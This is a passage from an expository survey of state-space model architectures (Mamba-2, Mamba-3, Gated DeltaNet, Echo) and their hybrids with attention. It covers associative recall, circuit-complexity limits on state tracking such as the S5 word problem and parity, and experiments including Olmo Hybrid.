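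The proof's limit on transformers concerns how far back attention reaches. An ordinary transformer can satisfy it because its attention covers the whole text, but it must keep a full cache. In experiments with very small models and limited attention, trained hybrids with about 2,000 parameters solved the task perfectly, while pure models with six times as many parameters reached about 90%. Layer order also mattered, since a hybrid with its attention layer first did no better than the pure models.

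### Recall without attention

Some researchers dispute that recall needs attention. Sridhar and Johansen (2026), in *Echo*, attribute the failures of SSMs to fading. Their model keeps some Mamba-2 layers and replaces attention with a layer whose fixed-size memory does not fade. This layer stores the sum of values written along their keys, as well as a table of how much the keys overlap, which it uses to undo the interference the overlap causes.

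Suppose the layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 4 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The sum is (7.4, 3.2), and reading it with (1, 0) gives 7.4, because the keys overlap. Multiplying the sum by the inverse of the overlap table turns it into (5, 1.25). Now (1, 0) returns 5, and (0.6, 0.8) returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 4. Both values are exact again. (The full method adds a small correction for stability and a filter that favours persistent patterns.)

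In models of about 50 million parameters, this layer answered every MQAR query correctly, even with 32 pairs and 4,096 distracting tokens between a pair and its query. A pure Mamba-2 scored about 3%, no better than chance. Sridhar and Johansen also report that the layer did better than hybrids with attention on five other retrieval tests.

These results show that a fixed memory can bridge long gaps, not that it can hold many facts. Keys in the 50-million-parameter model have 56 numbers each, so 32 keys can point in independent directions, and the correction can separate them. The correction would generally fail if the two-number example had a third key. The counting argument applies to Echo as it does to Mamba. The 3% for Mamba-2 is hard to reconcile with Dao and Gu's good results on MQAR. The long gaps may explain the difference, but so may the training settings, which strongly affected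 Mamba in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments. The paper's language models have only 180 million parameters, so nobody can yet say whether the method would replace attention in a large one.

### Hybrids in use

Companies that deploy fixed-state layers in large models have mostly chosen hybrids, though often without Mamba. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 uses Mamba-2 layers, and Falcon-H1 and Jamba also use Mamba. Qwen3.5 uses three GDN layers for every attention layer. Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of GDN that lets different parts of the state fade at different rates. Liou and colleagues also count later Qwen models up to Qwen3.8, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash among the hybrids in production as of October 2026.

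## State tracking: what the update rule cannot compute

Attention layers make up for Mamba's weak recall, but they do not help with state tracking, because transformers are bad at it too. In 2021, Gu, Dao and others argued that linear SSMs can simulate any recurrent network, which would let them track state as well as an RNN. Merrill and colleagues pointed out that this argument assumes an unlimited number of layers. They proved that with a fixed number of layers, S4 and Mamba face much the same limits as transformers.

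### Swapping five objects

Five objects start in the order A B C D E. Swapping the first two positions and then the second and third gives B C A D E. The same two swaps in the opposite order give C A B D E. A model therefore has to take the order of the swaps into account, not just count how often each one occurs.

An RNN can store the current arrangement and change it at every step. A linear update could do this too, if it could move numbers between entries of the state. But Mamba multiplies each entry by its own factor, which can shrink a number but can't move it. The term the layer adds to the state depends on the current token, not on what the state already holds.

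Several layers might still manage together what one layer can't. To rule this out, Merrill and colleagues used results about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it, or roughly the number of steps it needs when everything that can run in parallel does. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input, using a reasonable number of gates. These include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. In NC1, the gates are simpler, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The argument then runs as follows:

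1. Every problem that S4 or Mamba can solve with a fixed number of layers is in TC0.
2. The S5 word problem is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 translates easily into it. If it were in TC0, all of NC1 would be too.
3. TC0 is smaller than NC1.
4. Therefore, neither model can solve the S5 word problem for sequences of every length.

The proof about S4 and Mamba is new. By step i, the update rule has multiplied token j's contribution to the state by every factor from step j+1 to step i. In Mamba these factors are plain numbers, and a threshold circuit of constant depth can multiply or add a list of numbers. S4 multiplies by the same matrix at every step, and a constant-depth circuit can also raise a matrix of fixed size to a power. A circuit of constant depth can therefore compute a model with a fixed number of layers. The proof also covers Mamba-2, because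 its single factor is a special case of Mamba's factors.

The claim about S5 comes from a 1989 theorem by the computer scientist David Barrington.

### Chess, code and coins

The result matters outside mathematics because more familiar tasks can also require tracking swaps of five objects. Merrill and colleagues gave three examples, including a Python program that repeatedly swaps two entries of a list and a story in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma trade coins. Carl starts with the only coin that isn't a dime, and the task is to say who has it after the trades.

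The third example is chess, for which they gave a full proof. They placed a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. Six black moves exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, while the white king steps back and forth between a1 and b1 to use up White's turns. Other short series of moves exchange other pairs. A model has to solve the S5 word problem to determine whether the rook is back on a8 after a long game of this kind.

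However, the difficulty of state tracking depends heavily on the format of the text. The chess proof requires a notation that gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier. Merrill and colleagues note that an existing test of tracking objects in stories uses a format in which the task is not NC1-complete.

### Experiments with 60 changes

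Merrill and colleagues then trained small models on three sets of 60 possible changes. A5 contains the rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, and its word problem is as hard as that of S5. Z60 is addition on a clock with 60 positions, where order makes no difference. In A4×Z5 order matters, but the problem is still in TC0. Because the sets are the same size, any difference in difficulty should come from the rule for combining changes.

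The models read a sequence of changes and had to give the combined result after each one, which guides training more than a single answer at the end would. The team recorded how many layers each design needed to exceed 90% accuracy as the sequences grew to about 20 changes.

A simple RNN needed one layer for all three sets at every length. On A5 and A4×Z5, the transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer, and the transformer needed at least as many as S4 or Mamba, often more.

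The team also altered S4 to compute a full matrix from each token, which can move numbers around within the state. One layer of this model also solved all three tasks. Since its update is still linear, the model can process a training text in parallel. Linearity alone therefore does not stop Mamba from tracking state. Merrill and colleagues left open whether such a model would be practical for large-scale language modelling.

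The theorem predicts the A5 result but doesn't explain the failure on A4×Z5. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the models either can't represent a solution with a fixed number of layers or can't easily learn one. As with copying, the models had trouble well before they reached the proven limit, so training may also partly explain the A5 result.

### How much depends on the premises

TC0 is widely conjectured to be smaller than NC1, but Merrill, Li and colleagues still describe the conjecture as unproven in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 settled a related question about algebraic circuits. However, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Even if the conjecture is false, Mamba might still be unable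 to solve S5, because it can probably solve only some of the problems in TC0.

The theorem is also limited in practice because it concerns the hardest inputs at unlimited length. It doesn't rule out a model with dozens of layers that can follow every swap in a text of ordinary length. If a network could combine changes in pairs, it could combine 1,024 of them in ten rounds. Ordinary text is also easier than the worst case. If a story keeps mentioning who holds the coin, for example, the model can look up the latest mention.

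The theorem also assumes that the model answers as soon as it has read the input. A model that writes out the new arrangement after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time, to the arrangement it has just written. Writing about five names per swap takes extra time. The model must also go back and find the next swap in the list, which is a recall task, and pure Mamba models are bad at those. Merrill, Li and colleagues note that recall is important in the existing proofs of how much models can compute by writing out their reasoning.

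### Parity and the missing minus sign

Mamba also fails at parity, the light-switch problem, in which each 1 in the input flips the switch and each 0 leaves it alone. Parity is far easier than S5. It is in TC0 because threshold gates can count, so the theorem does not explain the failure. Lahoti and colleagues credit Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) and Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025), among others, with tracing the failure to the sign of the multipliers.

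Mamba can't track parity in the natural way, by storing a 1 and reversing its sign at every 1 in the input, because its multipliers are all positive. The model could instead count the 1s, but a later layer would then have to tell odd from even in a number that keeps growing, which eventually fails with limited precision. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (Li and Lu, 2026) cites several proofs that Mamba can't solve parity in finite precision for this reason.

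Grazzi and colleagues' remedy is to allow negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update multiplies the state in a given direction. For Gated DeltaNet (GDN), this only requires doubling one coefficient. Suppose two entries of the state are (5, 7) and the current key points in the direction (1, −1). At full strength, ignoring fading, GDN's usual update erases the difference between the entries, which gives (6, 6). With the coefficient doubled, the update reverses the difference and gives (7, 5).

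Allowing negative eigenvalues, the change that solves parity, also lets GDN swap two objects, so it can track rearrangements of five objects. But according to Merrill, Li and colleagues, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use GDN without negative eigenvalues, and Kimi Linear's related layer lacks them too.

### Mamba-3's rotating state

Mamba-3 solves parity by rotating the state. Lahoti and colleagues group its N numbers into pairs and treat each pair as a point in a plane. At each step, the model computes an angle for every pair from the current token and turns the point by that angle, in addition to the usual fading. For parity, a one should cause a half turn and a zero no turn at all. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, and ignoring fading, this gives:

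| Token | Turn | Total so far | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0° | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 180° | 180° | (−1, 0) |
| 0 | 0° | 180° | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | 180° | 360° | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 180° | 540° | (−1, 0) |

The state ends at (−1, 0), so the number of ones is odd. Other angles allow other kinds of counting. A third of a turn, for instance, returns the state to its starting point after every three ones.

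Lahoti and colleagues call this a complex-valued state, because a pair of numbers can represent one complex number, and multiplying it by a complex number of size 1 rotates the pair. Mamba had dropped the complex numbers of S4 because they didn't seem to help with language.

The model can get the same output without the added work of rotating the whole state at every step. Between token j's write to the state and token i's read, the state would turn by the total angle at i minus the total angle at j. The model can leave the state unrotated and turn B_j back by the total at j and C_i back by the total at i. When it multiplies the two, only the difference between the angles remains. In the parity example, the model writes (1, 0) at the start and reads it at the end with a (1, 0) turned by 540°, which gives −1.

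Many transformers already rotate their queries and keys this way, using rotary position embedding (RoPE). Their angles depend only on a token's position, whereas Mamba-3 computes its angles from the content of the text. The state itself still only fades and accumulates, so Mamba-3 can reuse Mamba-2's fast methods. With N = 128, its core step took about 23% less time than Mamba-2's. Lahoti and colleagues wrote the two programs with different tools, so the comparison mainly shows that rotation adds little computing time.

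The experiments tested state tracking on parity and on modular arithmetic, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. The models were trained on short sequences and tested on longer ones. The scores are scaled accuracies in percent. Guessing would get half of the parity questions right, but it evidently scores about zero on this scale.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
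|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 with ordinary RoPE | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

A comparison of three versions of Mamba-3 shows that the rotation has to depend on content, since ordinary RoPE hardly helped. GDN did slightly better than Mamba-3 on both kinds of arithmetic.

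Lahoti and colleagues write that Mamba-2 and the version of Mamba-3 without rotation performed no better than random guessing. That is hard to reconcile with Mamba-2's score of 47.8 on arithmetic without brackets, which shows that it learned part of that task. It is unclear why Mamba-2 did so much better than Mamba-3 without rotation, but it may be because Mamba-2 has a small extra step that mixes neighbouring tokens, which Mamba-3 leaves out.

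### Why rotation does not solve S5

Two rotations in the same plane have the same effect in either order, because their angles add. Each pair of numbers in Mamba-3 always rotates in its own plane, so the order of a single layer's rotations doesn't matter. But the order of swaps can change the result, so these rotations can't reproduce the two swaps that turned A B C D E into B C A D E in one order and C A B D E in the other.

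Several layers can, in principle, handle some tasks in which order matters. For example, the six rearrangements of three objects correspond to the ways of turning and flipping a triangle. One layer could track whether the number of flips so far is odd, and the next could use the result to set the direction of each turn, clockwise or anticlockwise. Sets of changes that break down into such steps are called solvable. A4×Z5 is solvable, but A5 and S5 are not.

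A state that rotated in three dimensions could track A5, because A5's 60 rearrangements match the 60 rotations that leave a regular icosahedron looking the same. But the order of rotations matters in three dimensions, so the model could no longer just add up angles.

The addition of angles that makes Mamba-3 efficient also appears to keep it within TC0. A constant-depth threshold circuit can add a list of angles just as it can multiply a list of fading factors, so Merrill and colleagues' proof should carry over. Lahoti and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and state that by state tracking they primarily mean problems within TC0, such as parity. Mamba-3 therefore addresses the criticism about parity but not the one about S5.

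Its score of 87.8 on arithmetic with brackets, at the lengths tested, doesn't show that the model could handle any amount of nesting. Nested expressions with multiplication can encode logical formulas, and evaluating those is another NC1-complete problem.

Combining Mamba-3 with attention wouldn't help with S5 either. If both kinds of layer stay within TC0, so does any fixed stack of them.

### Tracking and recall in one task

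GDN with negative eigenvalues is a more promising layer to combine with attention. The Allen Institute for AI used it in Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with three GDN layers for every attention layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues proved that this combination can solve a problem, which they call state-based recall, that neither part can solve alone.

Suppose a program defines a list of bits, 0, 1, 0, 0, and two variables, a = 3 and b = 1. It swaps a and b, then returns the bit at position a, counting from zero. The result is 1, but without the swap it would be 0. The full problem has five variables, any number of swaps and a list of any length. A transformer can't track the swaps if TC0 is smaller than NC1, and a recurrent model can't store the list once it is long enough.

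A hybrid can use its GDN layers to work out the final value of `a` and then look up that position with attention. It can also look up the bits for all five variables first and then swap the bits.

Merrill, Li and colleagues trained small models on short programs of this kind. In the pure tracking task, which had five possible answers, GDN and the hybrid were nearly perfect at every length, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without negative eigenvalues, GDN scored 22% after 128 updates, about the same as guessing, and the hybrid scored 36%. In the pure recall task, the transformer and the hybrid did well, but GDN dropped to 68% with a list of 128 bits, where guessing gives 50%.

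Only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues remained essentially perfect when the task required both abilities. The hybrid without them fell to 57% at the largest size. In these tests, combining attention with a recurrent layer was not enough unless the recurrent layer could track state.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary language models. The full Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3, a comparable transformer, on the MMLU exam questions with 49% fewer training tokens. Merrill, Li and colleagues argue that a more expressive model can learn more of the many small tasks implicit in its training text, and so makes better use of the data. But the two models differ in more than their ability to track state, so the comparison can't show that state tracking caused the gain. On code, where the theory suggests the benefit should be clearest, the hybrid scored 17.1 after its main training phase,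 against 19.6 for the transformer. After a further phase, the hybrid was slightly ahead, at 32.9 to 32.1.
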